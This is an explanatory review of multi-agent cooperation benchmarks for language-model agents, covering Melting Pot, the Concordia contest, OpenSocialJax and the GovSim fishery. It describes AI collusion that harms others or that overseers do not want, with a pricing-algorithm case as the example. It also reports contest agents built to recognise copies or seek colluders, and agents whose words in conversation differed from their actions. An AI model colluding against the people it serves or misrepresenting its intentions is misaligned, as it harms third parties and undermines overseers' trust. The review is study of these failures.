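# What Multi-Agent Cooperation Benchmarks Reveal About the Coordination Limits of Language-Model Agents

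## What cooperation tests measure, and why the results bear on risk

A multi-agent cooperation benchmark is a standard test in which researchers place several AI systems in one simulated situation, such as a fishery or a price negotiation, and score how well the systems act together. Most recent benchmarks use large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Companies already use these models to process documents, answer customers and write code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that one firm's systems will increasingly have to deal with those of its suppliers and customers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) objected that developers were testing such systems one at a time, even though errors that do little harm in a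 single system can compound across many.

### Agents and the worlds researchers put them in

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. In each round, the model writes a plan and a next action, and the program carries out the action and feeds the result back as new text. According to Reid and colleagues, this loop separates an agent from a chatbot answering a single question, because it lets the system try a different action after one fails.

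The scaffold is the code around the model. It supplies the instructions, stores a record of earlier events and gives the model ways to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI risks backed by more than 30 countries, lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the usual tools. Some writers, including Reid and colleagues, call the part that runs the loop a "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the additions, but "scaffold" can cover both. A good scaffold can improve the same model's performance, so a benchmark score always measures the model and scaffold together. Reid and colleagues also caution that saying an agent "plans" or "negotiates" describes its outputs and does not imply a human-like mind behind them.

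In Concordia, an open-source, text-only simulator, a component called the Game Master keeps track of the world the agents share. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) explains that each agent receives a description of what it can observe and replies with what it attempts to do. The Game Master then determines what actually happens, reports the outcome to the agents and calculates the scores. Other tests need only a prompt that describes the payoffs and asks for one move.

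Researchers must also decide which partners the agent will meet. Smith and colleagues keep the background population, the pre-built partners that the tested agent interacts with, separate from the rules of the environment, so a researcher can change the partners without changing the rules. Some of these partners are naively generous, some are stubborn, and some cooperate only if others do.

A cooperation test can use self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model, or cross-play, in which different models play each other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for instance, had six models play each other in every possible match-up in *CoopEval*. Self-play takes fewer resources to run, but its results are harder to interpret. Copies may be able to predict each other without communicating, as Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior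 for AI*. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might also reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, and cooperate for that reason. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" in 1983, and decision theories differ over when the reasoning is sound. Cooperation in self-play therefore doesn't show that a model would cooperate with a different model.

### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

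Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither cares which, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In a pure coordination problem like this one, the parties share a goal that they can reach in several ways, and the only difficulty is settling on the same one. If the drivers can talk, one announces a side and the other follows, and as Hammond and colleagues observe, neither has any reason to lie or deviate.

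Two agents share a goal, in the strict sense used here, when they rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Two sprinters who both want the gold medal don't share a goal, because only one of them can win. Relay team-mates come closer because they win or lose together, but even they usually have some private preference about who gets the glory. AI agents are unusual in that a developer can give two of them exactly the same objective.

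In a social dilemma, talking may not be enough, because each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, choose once and at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect (serve themselves at the other's expense). Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs, with A's points first in each pair.

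| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **A defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one more point in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

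A formula makes the trap easier to see. Write $c_A = 1$ if A cooperates and $c_A = 0$ if A defects, and likewise $c_B$ for B. The whole table then reduces to

$$u_A = 1 - c_A + 2c_B$$

where $u_A$ is A's payoff. Cooperating costs the player 1 point and gives the other player 2. A controls only $c_A$, which enters with a minus sign, and everything that could make A better off is in B's hands. Meanwhile each act of cooperation raises the combined total by a point, from 2 when both defect to 4 when both cooperate.

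The argument for defecting assumes that the game is played once and that the players care only about points. If the same two players meet repeatedly, remember what happened and do not know which round is the last, a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds, so defecting is no longer automatically the better move.

With more than two players, the same structure appears as a public goods game. A public good, such as a lighthouse or a flood wall, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. The payoffs in *CoopEval*'s three-player version match a simple example. Each player starts with one unit and may put it in a common pot, which grows by half and is shared equally among all three. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units. If one holds back, that player ends with 2 and the contributors with 1 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps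 1. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who gave it, so a player always ends with more by holding back, but all three end with less if everyone holds back than if everyone contributes.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a shared pasture, is a stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. People are tempted to take too much from it, whereas with public goods they are tempted to give too little. A fishing crew keeps all of any extra catch, while every crew shares the loss from having fewer fish left to breed. Simulated fisheries run over time, so agents can watch one another and respond. Hammond and colleagues note that when one agent starts to over-exploit a resource, the others often take more too, which speeds up the collapse. Agents need restraint, but someone also has to work out how much the stock can bear.

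Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Haggling is another. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a deal to no deal, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one.

### Inability, unwillingness and the test itself

Suppose an agent in a simulated fishery takes too many fish and the fish population collapses. It gets the same score whether it miscalculated the sustainable catch, calculated it correctly and took more anyway, or was prompted to earn as much as it could for itself and so did roughly what the researchers asked.

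Researchers separate the possible causes with the terms capability, what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the usual model of a test, the chance of success rises steadily with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

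Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. Apart from a scaling factor,

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

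where $\theta$ now stands for the strength of the tendency. Success is likely only when the tendency lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$.

Their example is a system that likes the colour red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. The system can count the money, but if the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight liking for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will make it fail. Cooperation should work similarly, in that a mild reluctance to share may show up when little is at stake but not when sharing brings a large gain.

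*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends this approach to cooperativeness, on a scale from −3, an extreme refusal to work with others, to +3, extreme over-cooperation. At −2 or +2, only very high stakes override the tendency, and at −3 or +3 nothing does. Over-cooperation is worth measuring because an agent that helps anyone who asks will do well on many benchmarks but will also help a swindler.

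Low scores are also weak evidence of inability because a better prompt or scaffold may reveal an ability the test missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same assessment, success on a capability test depends heavily on which examples the testers choose and how they word the instructions, which makes it hard to establish that a system lacks a capability.

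Cooperative behaviour is as hard to interpret as its absence. Perrault and Wilder divide the causes of cooperation into agents' willingness to cooperate and their means of doing so, such as a message channel, a reputation system or a way to make binding commitments. They then imagine an agent that gives up some of its credits so that another agent gets more. It might value the other's success for its own sake, expect a favour in return, or be helping a partner whose goals resemble its own. The motive matters for prediction because, when interests diverge, an agent that cares about its group should keep helping, while one that helps only because of shared goals should stop.

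Perrault and Wilder's remedy is to change one thing at a time. For example, researchers can vary only whether the other agent will learn of the decision. If the agent stops being generous when its partner won't find out, it was probably generous because it expected something in return. This inference holds only if secrecy changes nothing else about how the agent treats its partner. They want researchers to state such assumptions openly and to combine several designs.

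Two of their cautions apply to nearly every benchmark in the field. Experimenters can pay human subjects real money, but they mostly have to rely on a model to act as if fictional points mattered. Current models also do not seem to have settled dispositions towards cooperation, since reframing the task or the agent's role in the prompt can change their behaviour dramatically. A single score is therefore best read as a record of what a model did under one description of the situation.

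In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the correct choice for an agent told to maximise its own points. A benchmark may count this as a failure of cooperation because the group does worse, but the result does not show that the agent is unable to cooperate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals agree.

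Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite shared goals, as when two drivers keep to different sides of the road. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. The models are old, but the added failures came from incompatible rules, each sound on its own, rather than from weak driving skills.

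Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because goals differ. It includes any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where somebody could be made better off without making anybody worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 1 point but would get 2 if both cooperated. Hammond and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. The assistant serves its user well, but if many people had one, restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep. Making each agent faithful to its own user therefore does not remove this kind of problem.

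Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that the agents' overseers do not want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, which strongly suggests that the programs had adapted to keep prices high at drivers' expense. These programs were pricing algorithms, not language models, and they may have kept prices high without exchanging messages.

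Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at anticipating one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and which greater ability could make worse. Some of the skills that would prevent miscoordination or conflict could also help agents collude.

When language-model agents fail a cooperation test, the failure may offer some reassurance that they would also struggle to act together in dangerous ways. But it may also be a danger in itself, an early sign of the miscoordination and conflict to expect once such agents handle real business for people with different interests.

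## Melting Pot and the Concordia contest: cooperating with strangers

Agents that have practised together may cooperate well with one another but badly with anyone else. To test for this, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a suite of multiplayer games called Melting Pot in 2021. The suite predates language-model agents. Its players were reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn points. They moved around small two-dimensional worlds.

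### Residents and visitors

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of about 85 test scenarios. Each combines the rules of a game, which the designers call a substrate, with a background population of bots that the tested agent has never met. The designers trained the bots by reinforcement learning too, so they didn't have to script every one by hand.

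A scenario runs in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent outnumber the bots. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, reports tests in a seven-player orchard game where five copies of the tested agent shared the apples with two exploitative bots. Resident mode shows whether a group keeps cooperating when a few members don't. If the bots are cooperative, it shows whether the group can maintain a good arrangement.

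In visitor mode, the tested agent joins a majority of bots. For example, the bots might take turns cleaning a river that everyone's food depends on, and a visitor does well if it notices the custom and takes its turn. Resident mode is mostly self-play, so an agent could succeed there because its copies share the same habits, yet fail as a visitor because it can't pick up the habits of others.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the orchard

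In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put language models into Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's orchard game. Players get one point for each apple they take. A new apple can grow on a bare patch of grass only if other apples are within two squares, and the chance depends on how many there are. Taking the last apple on a tree therefore kills the tree. The full map had six trees.

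GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about positions in a grid of symbols, so the researchers wrote a program that described each nearby object in a sentence, with its coordinates and the number of its tree. An agent could walk to a position, explore, stay put or fire a beam at another player, which removed that player for five steps. It couldn't send messages. GPT-4 chose the actions, while GPT-3.5 handled most of the scaffold's other work, such as planning and reflecting on past events.

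Mosquera and colleagues varied the agents' personalities and ran ten simulations for each variation. They gave some agents no personality and told others to be cooperative or selfish, with or without explaining what that meant in the orchard. The main measure was average points per agent.

The agents without a personality scored highest, followed by the selfish ones and then the cooperative ones. Mosquera and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to how the agents used the beam. Agents told to cooperate rarely fired it, apparently because the models took cooperation to mean not attacking anyone. But the beam was the only way to stop a player who was stripping a tree or to reduce crowding around it, so agents could score poorly even when they were trying to cooperate.

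The instructions made almost no difference to restraint. When the nearest apple was the last on its tree, agents moved towards it at a similar rate under every personality. All the agents' prompts explained the regrowth rule, including the fact that an emptied patch dies. The agents seem not to have worked out what the rule meant for their own actions, which looks more like inability than unwillingness. With only one tree on the map, cooperative agents kept it alive slightly longer than other agents did but gained no clear advantage.

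In other runs, two language-model agents played against two Melting Pot bots trained to harvest greedily and to attack. The bots earned more on average, but at least one agent beat a bot in half the simulations. The bots attacked almost five times as often as the agents, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. The paper is inconsistent about which side killed more trees, naming the agents in the main text and the bots in a caption.

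In a final variant, the researchers told every agent at the start that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two agents aimed 86% of their successful attacks at Pedro. So the agents could enforce restraint once they knew whom to target, but they did not have to work out who was over-harvesting, which is the harder part when the partners are strangers.

### People and newer models in the same games

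Several of the same researchers later compared GPT-4 agents with people. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) added a greedy bot to every orchard. They also removed apples at random one to three times per game, and each apple at risk had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing. Some groups could communicate, with people sending short voice messages and the models sending text.

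The score compared each group with a common undisturbed baseline on four measures: apples left, trees left, equality of consumption, and how long players waited between apples. A score of 1 means a match with the baseline. The researchers combined the four results $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_4$ with a harmonic mean,

$$\rho = \left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{1}{\rho_k}\right)^{-1}$$

which punishes a single bad result heavily. A group with three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 gets 0.57, where an ordinary average would give it 0.81.

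People consistently scored higher than the models, and communication helped them only a little because they already did well without it. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents considerably, but they still scored below the human groups, and their scores dropped sharply when apple losses were both frequent and severe. People and models ate at similar rates and shared about equally. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people most likely did better because they left the last apples alone. These players had also received a purely individual goal, to collect as many apples as possible.

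The researchers then had the human groups play a game four times as long, with slower regrowth. About 60% of the trees were still standing at the end. The researchers did not test the models in this version because the model groups had already been emptying the orchard before step 250.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and better models might not share its failures. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. They rebuilt two Melting Pot games with hidden rules that change between episodes. In the orchard game, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast a new one replaces it, and there are about 60 million possible sets of rules. In the river game, Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is clean, and agents must find out by trial and error which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five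 agents play five rounds under the same rules and keep notes between rounds. They can't talk, and each is told in its prompt that only its own points count.

Every team of identical models emptied the orchard in every round. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going much longer than the others and earned 13.5 points per agent, against 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. Ignorance is a poor explanation for Claude's failure, unlike in the GPT-4 experiments, because one Claude agent wrote the lesson "Never take the last 3 of a patch" after the first round. From the third round on, almost all of the Claude agents had stopped holding back because they expected the others to strip the trees anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

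The rivals were four other copies of Claude, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. Each agent responded sensibly to what it saw, but together they produced the outcome each was complaining about. This was not an inability to understand the game. Calling it a settled unwillingness to share would also be too strong, because each agent had been instructed that only its own points counted.

A side experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this reading. They gave some GPT-6 Luna agents an extra instruction to care about the whole group and told others to care only about themselves. With the same model and rules, teams of only group-minded agents earned more per agent in both games than teams of only selfish agents. In the orchard, however, a selfish agent always earned more than a group-minded one facing the same partners, so agents still had an incentive to defect.

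The river game produced a slower kind of failure. To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, the researchers computed an effective number of cleaners,

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. The number is 5 if all five clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. It fell over the rounds for nearly every model. A fall can be harmless if agents are specialising, and teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept the total amount of cleaning high. Both GPT-6 models and two Chinese models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. An agent's notes could make the slide look like good sense: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

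Guo and colleagues also mixed five different models in one game, which comes close to Melting Pot's visitor mode, since each model is alone among strangers. In the river game, the Claude agent noticed that another player never cleaned, but kept cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the trees were depleted as fast as they were under the weaker models. One agent's restraint can't preserve apples that four others are picking, whereas one agent can clean the river for the whole group. These results rest on three sampled sets of rules per game, so small differences between models mean little.

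### The Concordia contest

The orchard and river games leave out most of what people do when they cooperate with strangers, such as bargaining, making promises and persuading each other. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, was meant to include these. Smith and colleagues kept Melting Pot's separation of rules from partners and its resident and visitor modes, but adapted the test for agents that talk.

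The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* likens the worlds Concordia creates to those of tabletop role-playing games. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes dividing a simulation into scenes, each with a fixed place, cast and set of events, so that free-form talk still leads to the choices the experimenter wants to study. In the contest, a language model turned the outcomes into points.

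The organisers built five families of scenario and, before the competition started, tagged each with the skills they expected it to demand.

| Scenario family | What the agents do | Skills tagged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub to meet in; they have different favourites, and a pub may be closed | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | negotiation, calculation |
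| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate a defence pact against raiders and must keep their own villagers on side | negotiation, persuasion |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers facing pay cuts decide each day whether to strike | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

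The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the teams competed only on the scaffold. The organisers fixed the model to keep costs down and to prevent richer teams from buying a better one. They also limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step.

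For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day to a public set of scenarios and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, with different times, places, partners and numbers of players. Most partners offered a chance to cooperate, but the organisers included some that didn't, to catch agents that would cooperate with anybody. A team therefore had to write an agent without knowing which character it would play, where, or with whom. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment of choosing the rules of a society before learning one's place in it.

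### The strike

The labour scenario shows the problem such an agent faces. Its characters are several workers, a labour organiser and a boss who has cut wages. Workers who strike lose the day's wage, but if enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise pay for everyone, including those who kept working.

A simplified model shows the temptation. Let $w$ be the wage that a striker gives up, $G$ the value of the pay rise to each worker, and $p$ the probability that the strike is exactly one worker short. One more striker changes the result only in that case, so for a worker who cares only about money, and only about today, striking pays when

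$$pG > w$$

If the day's wage is 1 coin and the rise is worth 5, a worker should strike only if there is more than a one-in-five chance that their joining will decide whether the strike succeeds. That chance is low both when hardly anyone else will strike and when more than enough people will. A strike can fail for either reason, even though every worker would have been better off if it had succeeded.

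The contest's agents could influence $p$ because the characters talk and the game runs over several days. An agent might promise to join if two others do, but it has to keep that promise the next morning or the others won't believe another. It might also shame a colleague who went to work. The scaffold has to keep track of who said what. The agent then writes its intended action, and the Game Master turns the day's decisions into events and pay.

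In resident mode, most of the workers run the same scaffold, but one or two outsiders may break the strike. In visitor mode, the tested agent is the only worker running its scaffold, and its colleagues have their own habits. It has to join them if they are ready to strike, but walking out alone only loses it pay if they never will. The tags for this scenario cover both communication and arithmetic, and an agent weak at either can lose.

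### Scores and rankings

A good result in one scenario may be worth more points than a good result in another, so Smith and colleagues rescaled each raw score $r$ to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible:

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The average score across all agents and scenarios was 0.426. The score measures how well the tested agent did for itself in scenarios designed so that doing well normally requires cooperation, not how often agents cooperated. The paper includes no human players for comparison, so it is hard to say how bad 0.426 is. Averages differed widely between scenarios, and one came close to 90% of the maximum.

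Teams had spent months tuning their agents, but only five of the 25 submissions did clearly better than a reference design that the organisers called the "rational agent". The other 20 were either statistically indistinguishable from it or clearly worse.

For the official ranking, the organisers used Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use, in which a player gains points by beating others and gains more for beating a strong one. The leading agent, MegaMind, reached 1588 and the rational agent 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected success rate of

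$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so if the organisers used that scale, MegaMind's 111-point lead meant coming out ahead of the baseline in about 65% of comparisons. This is a real advantage but hardly a crushing one.

The five best submissions and the rational agent then played one another in a cross-play final, and the order changed. MegaMind, which chose the "expert" personality best suited to counter its opponents from a set of several, fell from first place to last on Elo, below the baseline, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. An agent by Taehun Cha, fourth in the earlier Elo table, won under every method. Cha had designed it to look for common ground among the other players while also considering its own expected profit. One tournament can't show that this design is better in general, but it does show that an agent's ranking can change sharply when its partners change,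 which was the reason for testing with strangers.

Two teams tried to exploit the test's structure. One gave its agent a way to detect copies of itself, so that identical agents would cooperate. The other built an agent that looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it seemed to be in resident or visitor mode. Recognising copies can help in resident mode, where they are the majority, but it doesn't help an agent cooperate with strangers. The two agents came 20th and 23rd out of 26.

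### Where the agents struggled

Smith and colleagues estimated how much an agent's expected score changed when a scenario carried a given tag. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of ten to twenty percentage points. The organisers had fixed the tags before seeing any results, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit the scenarios where agents did badly.

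The tags are still imprecise because they apply to whole scenario families, and some apply to only one. Coordination is tagged only in the pub scenarios, and convention following only in the reality show. A low score in the pubs may therefore come from poor coordination or from anything else peculiar to those scenarios. The evidence on persuasion is stronger because four of the five families carry that tag. When the researchers estimated a profile of abilities for each agent, persuasion was also the main difference between the best agents and the baseline. The weakest agents stood out for failing to discourage antisocial behaviour.

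The transcripts point to more basic problems. Agents lost sight of the task, made selfish choices or stopped pursuing their own goals. In a survey, teams reported that agents often said one thing in conversation and then did another, a serious problem in a game about keeping promises. In one haggling scenario, an agent playing a fruit seller said it had paid two coins for each apple, offered them at one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. The seller was either bluffing or selling at a loss, but the language model that summarised its behaviour praised its flexibility and cooperative intent. Smith and colleagues used such summaries only to help interpret the scores, and this example suggests that they shouldn't be used for more.

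### What limits the results

In most cooperation tests, a low score might mean that the agents weren't trying to cooperate. That is less likely here, because the teams were competing for prizes and knew that the scenarios rewarded mutual gain. In effect, 25 teams searched for the best scaffold, which is a more serious attempt to draw out an ability than one researcher's prompt. However, they searched only scaffolds for a single model, Gemma 2. Smith and colleagues state that it at times failed to produce any meaningful output, and such failures reveal little about an agent's ability to cooperate.

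Overfitting is the other serious concern. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, probably because they had tuned their agents to the scenarios they could practise on. The organisers accept that this, rather than a limit on what language models can do, may explain the low results. Still, an agent that cooperates only in situations its makers have rehearsed has failed at what the contest set out to measure. The 0.426 score is therefore a reasonable description of how these agents handled unfamiliar scenarios, though a poor estimate of the model's potential.

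Of the 20 teams that answered the survey, 14 felt held back by a lack of computing power, and participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through. Besides measuring cooperation, the organisers wanted to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. They called this their primary goal in *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's look back at the event.

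The Concordia contest seems not to have been repeated, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the 2024 scenarios with a stronger model. The software is still in use. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 in 2025, and *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) reports simulations in which agents played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, to test whether they would become corrupt. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, which recreates psychology experiments, still used Gemma 2 in April 2026.

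Rerunning the contest with a newer model would be fairly easy, since the scenarios and the teams' code are available. Until somebody does, the contest's findings on persuasion and negotiation apply to a model far weaker than those now in commercial use. OpenSocialJax tested newer models, but its agents couldn't talk to one another, so its results don't show whether those findings still hold.

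## GovSim: sharing a fishery without emptying it

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language-model agents could manage a shared resource with nobody in charge. GovSim lets agents talk after every harvest, unlike OpenSocialJax. In its main scenario, five agents fish the same lake for up to twelve months. The standard test is self-play, with all five agents running on the same model.

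### A month on the lake

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, its maximum. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time at random until none are left. A mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

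The scaffold stores memories of past catches and conversations and prompts the agent to draw lessons from them. The prompt includes a description of how the fish reproduce, a price of $1,000 a ton and an instruction for each agent to maximise its own long-run income. It doesn't include how much the agents can safely catch, and it mentions no final month, so they have no obvious time to take all the remaining fish.

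That amount follows from the rules. Write $h(t)$ for the stock at the start of month $t$, $x$ for the group's total catch and $g$ for the growth factor, which is 2. The largest sustainable catch is

$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

or, in words, the most the group can take while still letting the stock recover to where it began. With $g = 2$, the condition becomes $x \le h(t)/2$, so the agents can take half the lake.

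Suppose five agents each catch 10 tons from a full lake of 100 tons. The remaining 50 tons double, so the lake is full again the next month. If they repeat this for a year, each agent ends with 120 tons. If each instead takes an equal fifth of the lake, 20 tons, in the first month, no fish are left to breed, and each agent finishes the game with 20 tons.

A smaller excess only delays the collapse. If each agent takes 15 tons, 25 remain and grow to 50, so the sustainable catch in the second month is only 5 tons each. If they all try to take 15 again, they empty the lake, because it holds only 50 tons and they want 75.

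The game also rewards small-scale cheating. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The 40 tons left in the lake grow to 80, so to refill the lake the group has to limit itself to 30 tons the following month, or 6 each. The cheat gains 10 tons and gives up 4, while each of the others loses 4. An agent that does the arithmetic perfectly can therefore still have a reason to overfish a little. But even a completely selfish agent earns far more from a lake that lasts than from emptying it, provided it expects the others to hold back.

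### Three stories with the same arithmetic

Piatti and colleagues also set the same game in two other scenarios. In the pasture scenario, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1% of its water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, just as the fish do.

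The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They report testing fifteen models, although their list contains sixteen. Each model played each scenario five times. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. In 2024, no model's survival rate exceeded 54%. Only five models had any successful runs.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
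|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Most of the other models usually used up the resource in the first month.

The headline figure is an average over three different sets of results. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo never lost the fishery, yet GPT-4-turbo lost the pasture after two months in every run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents have to track only one quantity, fish, rather than two, such as sheep and grass. That explanation fits the GPT models but not Claude 3 Opus, which did better with sheep than with fish and lost the river in the first month of every run. Five runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from a 20-point gap, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference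 between 100% and 0%.

Five agents that never fished would also survive, so Piatti and colleagues measured how well each group used the lake. Their efficiency score is the group's total catch as a share of the 600 tons that a well-run lake could yield in a year. GPT-4-turbo reached 91% in the fishery. GPT-4o reached only 59%, so it sustained the fishery but caught far less than it could have.

### Talk, a number and a greedy newcomer

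Piatti and colleagues tested how much the conversations mattered by removing them for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of their runs. Without discussion, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most of the conversations, the agents had settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

GPT-4-turbo sorted the agents' messages into types, and one of the researchers agreed with its detailed labels 72% of the time on a sample of 100. About 54% of the messages were negotiation, 45% were information sharing, and only 1% were excuses or punishment. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject. The successful groups seem to have agreed early on how much to catch and had little need for enforcement.

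GovSim's agents first talk to one another after the first harvest. The many one-month results, in which the agents empty the lake in the first month, therefore reflect a single harvest decision made without communication.

The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents lasted twelve months instead of one in the fishery and the pollution scenario, but still only one month in the pasture.

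The sentence prompts the agent to imagine everybody acting alike, and it also states the sustainable limit, which the agents kept miscalculating. The experiment can't show which of the two helped.

The newcomer test added a fifth agent after four GPT-4o agents had shared the resource for three months. The newcomer was instructed to care only about making money, not about whether the lake would have fish in the future, and it didn't know what the others had agreed. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch nearly halved.

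In one successful run, the newcomer took a large harvest at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. All five runs that survived the selfish newcomer were in the fishery, the scenario the established groups already handled well. The groups lost the pasture and the river every time.

### The case that the agents reasoned badly

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to an "inability to mentally simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions". On this view, the agents emptied the lake because they didn't foresee what would happen, and better reasoning would fix the problem without any change in their values.

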